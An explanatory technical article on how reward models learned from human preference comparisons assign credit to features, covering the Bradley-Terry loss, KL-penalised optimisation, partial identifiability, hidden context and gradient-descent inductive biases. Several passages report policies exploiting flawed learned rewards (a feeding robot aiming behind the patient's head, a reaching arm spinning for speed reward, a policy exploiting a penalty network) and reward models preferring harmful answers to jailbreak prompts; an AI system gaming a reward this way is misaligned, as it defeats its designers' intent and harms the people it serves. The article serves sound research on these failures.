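# Which features learned reward models credit, and the inductive biases behind them

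## How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that gives behaviour a numerical score. Developers train one to track what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A person can see which of two attempts is better, but it is hard to write a formula that scores them from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. The researchers asked people to compare pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, fitted a reward function to the answers, and used it to train simulated robots and Atari players. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human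 Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to text, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now a standard part of training language models.

Suppose people compare pairs of answers from a language model and usually choose the more accurate one, which is usually also the longer one. Their choices fit a reward for accuracy and a reward for length equally well. The people could probably say which property the model should reward, but a record of only their choices doesn't include their reasons.

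Real data can come very close to this. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by asking for more or less of qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and 51 practising lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and had 12 of the lawyers make 300 new judgements on pairs they had seen before. The win rate of the excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Length, or something that came with it, had clearly influenced the choices. It is harder to say whether it misled the lawyers, because a longer memo may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed more than the length.

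The reasons people give for their preferences do not always point to one property. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human comparisons, 49.4% of the written justifications contain words related to correctness and 31.2% contain words related to verbosity.

### Episodes, features and credit

An episode is one complete piece of behaviour that someone judges, such as a robot's trajectory or a language model's response to a prompt. The policy is the system that produces episodes, which developers train or select to score highly. A feature is any measurable property of an episode, such as whether an answer is correct, how many words it has, or how far a spoon ends up from a patient's mouth. Credit is the share of a reward that a learner attributes to a feature or a step.

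When a lawyer picks one memo over another, a learner cannot tell from that single judgement which feature the lawyer based the choice on, or which step (the paragraph or sentence) made the difference. These questions are separate, because a learner could find the decisive sentence and still be wrong about whether it counted for its content or for its confident tone.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that a clip's score is the unweighted sum of the rewards at each of its steps, so one judgment of the whole clip trains the reward for every step. Reward models for language models usually score the complete response, although Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that some reward models for mathematics and reasoning also score intermediate steps.

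### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models get from comparisons to scores by a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes it as the standard framework. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers episode A to episode B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

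If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, and equal scores give 0.5. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and developers often fix it by convention, for instance by shifting the scores to average zero. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

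Training runs the rule in reverse. The developers have a set of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and they look for the scoring function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, as

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

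For the pair with scores 2 and 1, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chose the response that scored 2, and 1.31 if the person chose the other. Each training step changes the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the average loss. The strength of the push to widen a pair's gap is one minus the predicted probability of the person's choice. When the model ranks the pair correctly, this is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and about 0.05 at a gap of 3, so pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin soon stop contributing much.

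The loss depends only on the two responses' scores, so it falls by the same amount whichever property of the preferred response widened the gap between them. If the preferred response is always both more accurate and longer, a score that rises with either property will lower the loss, and no number of such comparisons can rule out either one.

Human judges also make mistakes, and the plain rule treats a mistake on an obvious pair as nearly impossible. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs that the person could not compare.

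### The network that computes the score

For text, the function $r$ is usually a converted language model. Developers take a pretrained model, called the base model, and replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) with a linear layer that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. In the notation of Razin and colleagues, the score is $r(x, y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$, a weighted sum of the entries of the representation $h_{x,y}$ with learned weights $u$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* starts from a language model because the scorer has to understand language. Training on the comparisons then adjusts the new layer and the network beneath it together, starting from the features the network learned in pretraining.

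In the standard recipe, a reward model scores a response using only its output at the final token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that developers discard the outputs at all earlier tokens, in training and in use. The score therefore doesn't show which parts of the response produced it.

*RRC* (2026) lists two mainstream types of reward model, scalar and generative. A generative reward model is a language model that reads the responses and writes its preference as text. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses no separate scorer. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons and treats the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training as an implicit reward.

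The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons it did not see in training. Razin and colleagues define this as the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with ties counting half. A model that scored memos only by length would pick the better one in nearly all of the original pairs in *JudgmentBench*.

### Two ways to use a score

The simpler use is best-of-N selection. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) samples N summaries from an existing model, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one, with no further training. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) consider a toy model that is equally likely to produce a good or a bad output. The best of N is bad only if all N samples are bad, which has probability 1/2^N, so with N = 4 the selected output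 is good about 94% of the time. They also prove that the selected response beats a single ordinary sample at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4. Both results judge outputs by the reward model's own score.

The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers rarely let it maximise the score alone. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the language model as it stood after supervised training on example answers:

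$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of the new policy's probability for a response divided by the reference's, and averages this over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly divergence from the reference is penalized. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the score is usually given once, at the end of the response, while developers spread the penalty over the tokens.

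The argument for the penalty is that a reward model has learned from a limited range of responses and is reliable only on similar ones. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes how a policy can drift towards very different responses, including low-quality text or gibberish, that the reward model still scores highly.

The problem has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, *EXACT* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability to zero, under the condition that the probabilities sum to one. The logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ must then equal $r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant, which gives

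$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave, so there is only one such policy. It is the reference policy with every response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

If the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and their scores are again 2 and 1, the optimal policy picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference could produce. A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its score.

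The exponential can magnify small errors in the credit a reward model gives a feature. If the model adds 0.2 to the score for every extra hundred words, and β is 0.1, then each extra hundred words multiplies a response's relative probability by e², or about 7.4, all else being equal.

The size of the scores matters here, unlike in best-of-N, which uses only their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically, and so have the same accuracy on any test, but still produce different policies under the same penalty.

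Researchers also use the divergence to measure how far best-of-N moves from its starting model. Many papers, including *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took it to equal log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound. For N = 4 it gives 0.64, while the true value in their toy case is 0.46. The bound is close to the true value when N is not too large and every response is improbable, as long texts generally are.

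*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimising too hard against a learned score with either method harms the true objective. In its experiments, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score reached at a given distance from the starting policy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fitted a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. The law held for both best-of-N and policies tilted towards high reward.

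### Spurious features, inductive bias and three kinds of failure

A spurious feature correlates with reward in the training data but is not something the reward is meant to encourage. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it carries no further information about the true reward once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. The result depends on which episodes are used, and they define spuriousness on an audit distribution, the fixed set of episodes on which someone tests a reward model. The policy-induced distribution, meaning the episodes a policy produces after optimisation, may be quite different. If longer memos contain useful analysis that no other listed feature captures, then length is informative on those memos, and the test does not count it as spurious even though nobody wants length for its own sake.

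When accuracy and length fit the comparisons equally well, the reward model's inductive bias determines which gets the credit. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one explanation over others that fit its data equally well. It can come from the training procedure, the architecture or the base model. Razin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with the implicit kind that DPO defines, using the same language models, data and loss. The two kinds differed only in how they computed the score from the language model, but the implicit ones generalized worse to paraphrased or translated responses.

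Three terms for what can go wrong are easy to confuse. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) defines reward misidentification as learning a reward that predicts held-out judgements well but yields bad behaviour when a policy optimises it. Reward hacking is raising the measured reward, learned or hand-written, without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. In goal misgeneralisation, the training reward is correct, but the policy learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the goal in training, and keeps pursuing it in new situations where the two no longer occur together.

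Tien and colleagues found a case of misidentification in a simulated feeding robot. In most of the training trajectories, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. A signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, therefore predicted the preferences about as well as the true distance. The learned reward ranked 97.6% of the test pairs correctly, but a policy trained on it moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The learned reward scored that policy more than twice as high as one trained on the true reward.

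## What comparisons cannot determine

Different reward functions can predict the same choices equally well, so a reward model's accuracy doesn't show that it has learned the right one. Rewards learned from comparisons are partially identifiable, which means that even unlimited data would only narrow them down to a set of possible reward functions. Whether this does any harm depends on which functions are in that set.

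### Shifts that depend only on the prompt

Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, adding a bonus $b(x)$ to every response to prompt $x$ changes none of its predictions:

$$\big(r(x,A)+b(x)\big)-\big(r(x,B)+b(x)\big)=r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding the same bonus to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the likelihood of the recorded choices unchanged, even if the bonus differs between prompts. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

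A bonus $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt is harmless for training a policy. Best-of-N picks the same response with or without it, and in the exact solution for the penalised objective, the factor $\exp(b(x)/\beta)$ multiplies every response's weight equally and cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The bonus does matter when comparing scores across prompts, for instance to find the questions a model answers worst. Because it can differ between prompts, a score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better.

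The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states more generally that comparisons can identify only those directions in a model's parameters that change reward differences. A term that adds three points to every answer about medicine cancels out when two answers to the same medical question are compared. The prompt can still affect how much credit a feature of the response should get. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose best level is probably higher for a summary than for creative writing. That interaction changes reward differences, so comparisons contain information about it.

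The Bradley-Terry model sets the scale of the scores by assuming a fixed amount of noise in people's choices. Some reward models also learn a separate spread for each response, to represent how much its value varies. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons then cannot determine the scale either, since doubling every mean and every spread predicts the same choices. To resolve this, it uses a different kind of label, which gives the probability that a response's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. The two probabilities together determine the mean and the spread.

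### Features that exchange credit

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and length, and in every training pair the preferred answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The gap between the scores is then the sum of the two weights, and any weights with the same sum fit the data equally well. They disagree about a pair that the data do not contain, in which a short accurate answer competes with a long inaccurate one:

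| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Gap in the training pairs | Predicted chance that people choose the short accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 12% |
| 5 | −3 | 2 | over 99.9% |

More training pairs of the same kind would not separate the four rows, and neither would test pairs from the same source.

To separate the effects of different features, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require every combination of the prompt and response features that affect the reward to have some chance of appearing in the data. No amount of data can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features, and separating those of strongly correlated features takes a lot of data. In the original legal comparisons of *JudgmentBench*, only about seven pairs in a thousand could help to separate quality from length.

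Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two, so within each task colour predicted the preference as well as size did. The researchers then swapped the colours. A standard reward model that received each cube's size and colour as numbers still ranked 98.7% of the swapped pairs correctly when pushing, but only 54.0% when picking up. Given camera images instead, the model ranked only 16.7% correctly for picking up and 5.3% for pulling, which means it usually gave the higher score to the cube with the familiar colour.

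The comparisons favoured neither size nor colour in either version, so something else determined which feature the reward model credited. The form of the input is an obvious candidate, but the image version also used fewer and longer clips.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function would remain with infinite data. They consider environments with a finite number of states and attach a reward to each transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. For any source of data, the possible reward functions fall into classes whose members would all produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless if all the members of a class also give the same result in use, such as the same optimal policies.

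In the most favourable case analysed, a person compares every possible fragment of behaviour, down to single transitions, and makes mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Unlimited comparisons of this kind would determine the reward of every transition that can occur.

If the person compares only complete trajectories, the comparisons leave the reward undetermined in two ways. Transitions that no trajectory can reach can have any reward. Rewards can also move between steps through potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state. If $\Phi$ is the same for every starting state, all totals shift by the same amount and every comparison stays the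 same. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, but it does change which steps appear to earn the reward.

In this setting, human error makes comparisons more informative. If people make more mistakes on close pairs, the error rate shows how close each pair is, whereas error-free comparisons would give only the order of the trajectories. Order alone is not enough to choose between options when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose three outcomes are worth either 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. The order is the same, but an even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 5, which is more than the middle outcome in the first case and less in the second. Inferring closeness from error rates depends on people erring in precisely the assumed way, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to match such assumptions perfectly.

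The theorems also assume that the comparisons cover all behaviour possible in the environment. A real dataset covers a small part of it and constrains the reward much less outside that part. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues argue that when a learned reward is moved to a new environment where the reachable states are very different, the reward will mostly depend on the learner's inductive bias. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes working with the whole set of rewards that fit the data, so that an application doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of one.

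### Judgements that depend on missing information

The discussion so far has assumed that all the judgements reflect one true reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) drops that assumption. It defines hidden context as anything that influences a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the judge was or which instructions the judge followed.

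Their example is a chatbot that helps students with college admissions and learns from its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers lose one unit of value when an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20%, who are low-income students, gain twenty. Mentioning it is then worth 3.2 units on average, but 80% of the choices favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. If the low-income students gained only one unit, the average would be −0.6, and leaving the grant out would be better on average. The recorded choices would be the same in both cases, provided each person always picks the answer they value more.

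Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem affects every deterministic learning algorithm. Even with unlimited comparisons, there is some population for which the algorithm's ranking differs from the ranking by average value. They also show that standard training on a uniform random sample of pairs ranks each response by its average chance of beating the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking matches the ranking by average value when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response (under mild conditions on that variation). The two rankings can differ when a few people care much more about some responses than about others.

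They tested a case of hidden context in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Judges chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the training data for a reward model trained on both halves doesn't include which criterion the judge used. The researchers used reward models to score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful response for 52.4% of the prompts, one trained on the harmlessness half did so for 3.7%, and one trained on both halves did so for 25.1%.

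Some of this can be detected. The researchers also trained models that output a distribution of possible scores for each response, and calculated what share of the variation in scores was explained by the visible text. With one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.

Hidden context can also make a feature look more valuable than it is. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a dataset in which users judge the answers to their own prompts. Medical experts ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. A reward model could learn that jargon is good in answers to specialised questions, even though a layperson with the same question would prefer plain language. Assigning prompts to judges at random would break the link between the question and the judge's expertise,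 though the judges would still disagree.

### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Tien and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of these failures in rewards learned from preferences. They used simulated tasks with a known true reward, which let them check the learned reward and the resulting policy separately. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. Feeding is the spoon task described earlier, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

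For each task they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then varied how often it acted at random, from never to always, to get behaviour of varying quality. They took 324 trajectories, formed all 52,326 possible pairs, and labelled each pair by the true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes. They then fitted a small neural network to the labels, trained a policy on its scores for a million steps, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward. In the table, the number before each slash is for the policy trained on the learned reward, and the number after is for the one trained on the true reward.

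| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Learned reward obtained | True reward obtained | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 0.100 / 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 0.603 / 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 0.013 / 0.970 |

In all three tasks the learned reward scored the worse policy higher, so the fault was in the reward and not in the reinforcement learning. The test could not reveal this because the test pairs came from the same kind of partly random expert behaviour as the training pairs, and that behaviour rarely or never included what the optimised policies did.

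A few positions of the spoon show how the feeding robot's signed distance could pass for the true one. Take only the part of the reward that concerns the distance to the mouth, and measure it in units of 10 cm. Let $s$ be positive when the spoon is in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and negative behind it. The correct reward is $-|s|$, and the robot's learned reward behaved more like $-s$:

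| Position of the spoon | $s$ | Correct reward, $-\lvert s\rvert$ | Signed reward, $-s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 10 cm in front | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The two forms differ only behind the mouth, where few training trajectories went. Tien and colleagues calculated how the learned score responded to small changes in each input and confirmed that the robot had learned the signed form. A correct reward's response to the spoon's position would change sign at the mouth, but the learned reward's response stayed nearly constant.

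### Inputs, noise and model size

Tien and colleagues then varied the set-up to see what made the problem worse. Distractor features are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, they include the speeds at which the joints turn, which happened to be slightly higher in high-reward states. The learned reward gave speed a small positive weight, and the policy folded the arm and spun it so fast that the reward for speed outweighed the reward lost by missing the target. Performance in Reacher improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors the researchers removed. In Feeding, removing them did not help, because the distance to the mouth does affect the true reward, and the learned reward's only error was in how it depended on that distance.

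Errors in the labels sharply reduced policy performance, while test accuracy stayed high. The researchers simulated four kinds of judge: one that chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, one that gives more weight to later steps, one that skips pairs when both trajectories are poor, and one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy with the Bradley-Terry judge and the skipping judge was at least as high as with perfect labels, even though the Bradley-Terry judge mislabelled almost 3% of the pairs.

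Larger networks did not reliably help either. Results improved steadily with network size only on Feeding with the largest dataset. In one comparison, a larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training states (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states the policy visited during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

Missing inputs caused one of the largest failures. With information about the food's location hidden, the policy trained on the learned reward brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food, succeeding 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% with full information. A policy with the same restricted inputs but trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the task was feasible without that information. The reward model could not credit a feature it did not receive, and it put too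 much weight on others.

In Itch Scratching, the reward model failed even though it had all the information it needed. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. Adding data, enlarging the network and removing distractors did not solve the task, but performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that the network learned simple correlations that held throughout an episode instead of a rule that combined several conditions.

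### Data coverage

More data helped somewhat. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the success rate from 0.057 to 0.603 in Feeding, but only from 0.040 to 0.100 in Reacher and from 0 to 0.013 in Itch Scratching. In a task with a simulated running robot, the reward learned from the smallest dataset ranked the worse of two policies higher, while the reward learned from the largest ranked them correctly. Tien and colleagues attribute this to a true reward that depends almost entirely on forward speed. The larger datasets had 67 times as many comparisons but drew them from only about eight times as many trajectories, so they contained less new behaviour than the number of pairs suggests.

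In the simplified feeding example, every pair with both spoons in front of the mouth has the same loss under the correct reward and the signed one. The losses differ when a spoon at the mouth is compared with one 10 cm behind it. If the judge chooses the spoon at the mouth, the loss is 0.31 under the correct reward and 1.31 under the signed one. But if only one pair in a hundred is like this, the average loss differs by just 0.01, and a small benefit elsewhere can outweigh it. Collecting more trajectories that pass behind the head raises the proportion of such pairs, but collecting ten times as many pairs in the same way does not.

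Hwang and colleagues measured how the number of comparisons affected a reward model trained jointly on picking up and placing. On the picking-up task, the model ranked 57.3% of the colour-swapped pairs correctly with 200 comparisons per task and 69.3% with 2,000. Another method, which used the stated reason that one cube was larger, improved from 73.3% to 91.3%, because the reason supplied information missing from the choices.

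Variety had a clearer effect in their camera-image experiments. A reward model trained only on pulling ranked 5.3% of the swapped pulling pairs correctly, while one trained on all four tasks, in which the larger cube was sometimes red and sometimes blue, ranked 58.7% correctly. The joint model was also trained on four times as many comparisons, so variety may not explain all of the gain. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, because different kinds of data from a single environment tend to share the same ambiguities. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend varying particular features of responses when collecting preferences, instead of relying on the combinations that happen to occur.

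In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues tried to cover the behaviour that matters by collecting data from the policy itself. They repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and updated both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They also tried to keep the policy near the training data by subtracting a penalty from the reward, based on a network trained to distinguish its behaviour from that data. The policy learned to exploit that network too, and performance got worse.

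Choosing comparisons for what they would reveal may be more effective. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) had a simulated agent cross a grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in successful episodes still water coincides with reaching the goal. Their method picks the episodes expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward and places each in a complete ranking. In a version with lava on the grid, it achieved an average return of 17.7 over five runs, against 8.7 for standard training with the same number of comparisons. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, and much of the difference came from how often a run learned to reward the wrong feature, which happened in some of the standard training runs but not others.

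## How training chooses among features that fit

When several features fit the comparisons equally well, the training procedure determines how much credit each one gets. Reward models learn by gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps. The early steps favour features that widen the reward gap between answers in many pairs with only a small change in the parameters. These tend to be features that vary a lot between answers, that a simple rule can detect, or that are easy to read from the network's internal representation.

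### Quality and length in a linear model

An invented example, not taken from any experiment, shows how size alone can decide the matter. A reward model scores answers with a weighted sum of quality and length, and both weights start at zero. In every training pair, the chosen answer leads by 1 on quality and by 3 on length, because it is, say, one grade better and 300 words longer. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each step changes the weights by

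$$\Delta(w_q, w_l) = \eta\,(1-p)\,(1, 3)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the person's choice. The steps get smaller as $p$ rises, but their direction never changes, so the weights always have the form $(c, 3c)$. The gap between the two scores is then $c \times 1 + 3c \times 3 = 10c$, and length contributes $9c$ of it, or 90%.

With a step size of 0.2, the first step gives weights of 0.1 and 0.3. The model now predicts the training choices with 73% confidence. But if a new answer is better than its rival by 1 and shorter by 3, it scores 0.8 lower, and the model gives it only a 31% chance of being preferred. Further training on the same pairs lowers that chance, because $c$ keeps growing and the ratio of the weights stays the same.

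Many other weights would fit the training pairs just as well. Gradient descent from zero finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares for a given gap, and those depend on the units. If the developers keep the same answers and choices but measure length in thousands of words instead of hundreds, the lead is 0.3 instead of 3. Length then contributes only 8% of the gap, and the model ranks the better but shorter answer correctly. In a neural network, nobody picks the units directly, and a feature's contribution depends on how strongly it changes the network's internal representation.

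Feature strength summarises such contests by giving each feature one number. The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one a trained model will follow when they conflict, and how decisively. In the linear example, the gap on a conflicting pair is $c(1^2 - 3^2)$, so a feature's strength is proportional to the square of its lead, which makes it 1 for quality and 9 for length. A third feature with a lead of 2 would have a strength of 4. If it competed with only one of the others in the training data, the model would follow it over quality but not over length. Strengths depend on the training method and the data, and one number per feature may not be enough for a neural network.

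### When a few pairs contradict length

Now suppose that in 5% of the pairs the better answer is shorter by 3, and people still choose it. Quality predicts every choice, and length predicts 95% of them. At the start the model gives each answer a 50% chance, so all the pairs push equally hard, and the first step follows their average lead. That lead is 1 on quality and 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7 on length. The exceptions have barely changed the direction of the first step. If training continues with the same step size and uses all the pairs at every step, the weights develop as follows:

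| Step | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Gap in ordinary pairs | Gap in the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 2.6 | −1.8 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.64 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.50 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 6.8 | 0.49 | 8.2 | 5.3 |

The model ranks 95% of the pairs correctly after one step, and its accuracy stays at 95% until about step 115, when it begins to rank the exceptions correctly. Developers who watched only the accuracy would see no progress in between and might stop training. A short run leaves length with most of the credit it gained in the first few steps, even though the data contain enough information to rule it out.

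Training a linear Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, so results about logistic regression apply to it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when some weights can classify all the data correctly, gradient descent converges to the direction of the maximum-margin solution. This solution has the smallest norm of any weights that score the preferred answer at least 1 higher than the other in every pair. In the example, it puts a weight of 1 on quality and 0 on length.

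The approach is very slow. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of steps, and the starting point does not affect the final direction. In the example, the weight on length never goes to zero at all. Once all the gaps are wide, each pair's push is roughly $e^{-\text{gap}}$. The ordinary pairs push the weight on length up and the exceptions push it down, and the two balance when

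$$0.95\,e^{-(w_q + 3w_l)} = 0.05\,e^{-(w_q - 3w_l)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_l = \frac{\ln 19}{6} \approx 0.49$$

Length's share of the credit shrinks only because the weight on quality keeps growing, and that weight grows logarithmically. Even after 10,000 steps, an extra 14 units of length outweigh one unit of quality. Test pairs that differ by 3 units of length would not reveal this, but a policy that can write very long answers might.

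Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derived the general pattern for linear classifiers. If a spurious feature takes the values $+B$ and $-B$ and agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of examples, the first training steps change its weight in proportion to $(2p-1)B$, which is 2.7 for the numbers above. They proved that the spurious feature's contribution then shrinks relative to the real feature's at a rate of one over the logarithm of training time, and more slowly the more often the spurious feature agrees with the label.

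They also checked that this happens in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious mark that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. Then they duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicates add no new information about how to separate the classes, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the mark than networks trained on the balanced one.

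### Where the linear example stops being a guide

Quality is unusually easy to use in this example because it is a single number and the better answer always leads by exactly 1. Suppose instead that in some of the ordinary pairs the chosen answer is only 0.1 better, though still 3 longer. Quality alone would need a weight of 10 to give these pairs a score gap of 1. Weights of 1.82 on quality and 0.27 on length also give every pair a gap of at least 1, and they are much smaller, so they are now the maximum-margin solution. Length keeps a positive weight however long training continues, and a new answer that is 0.1 better but 3 shorter than another answer gets a lower score.

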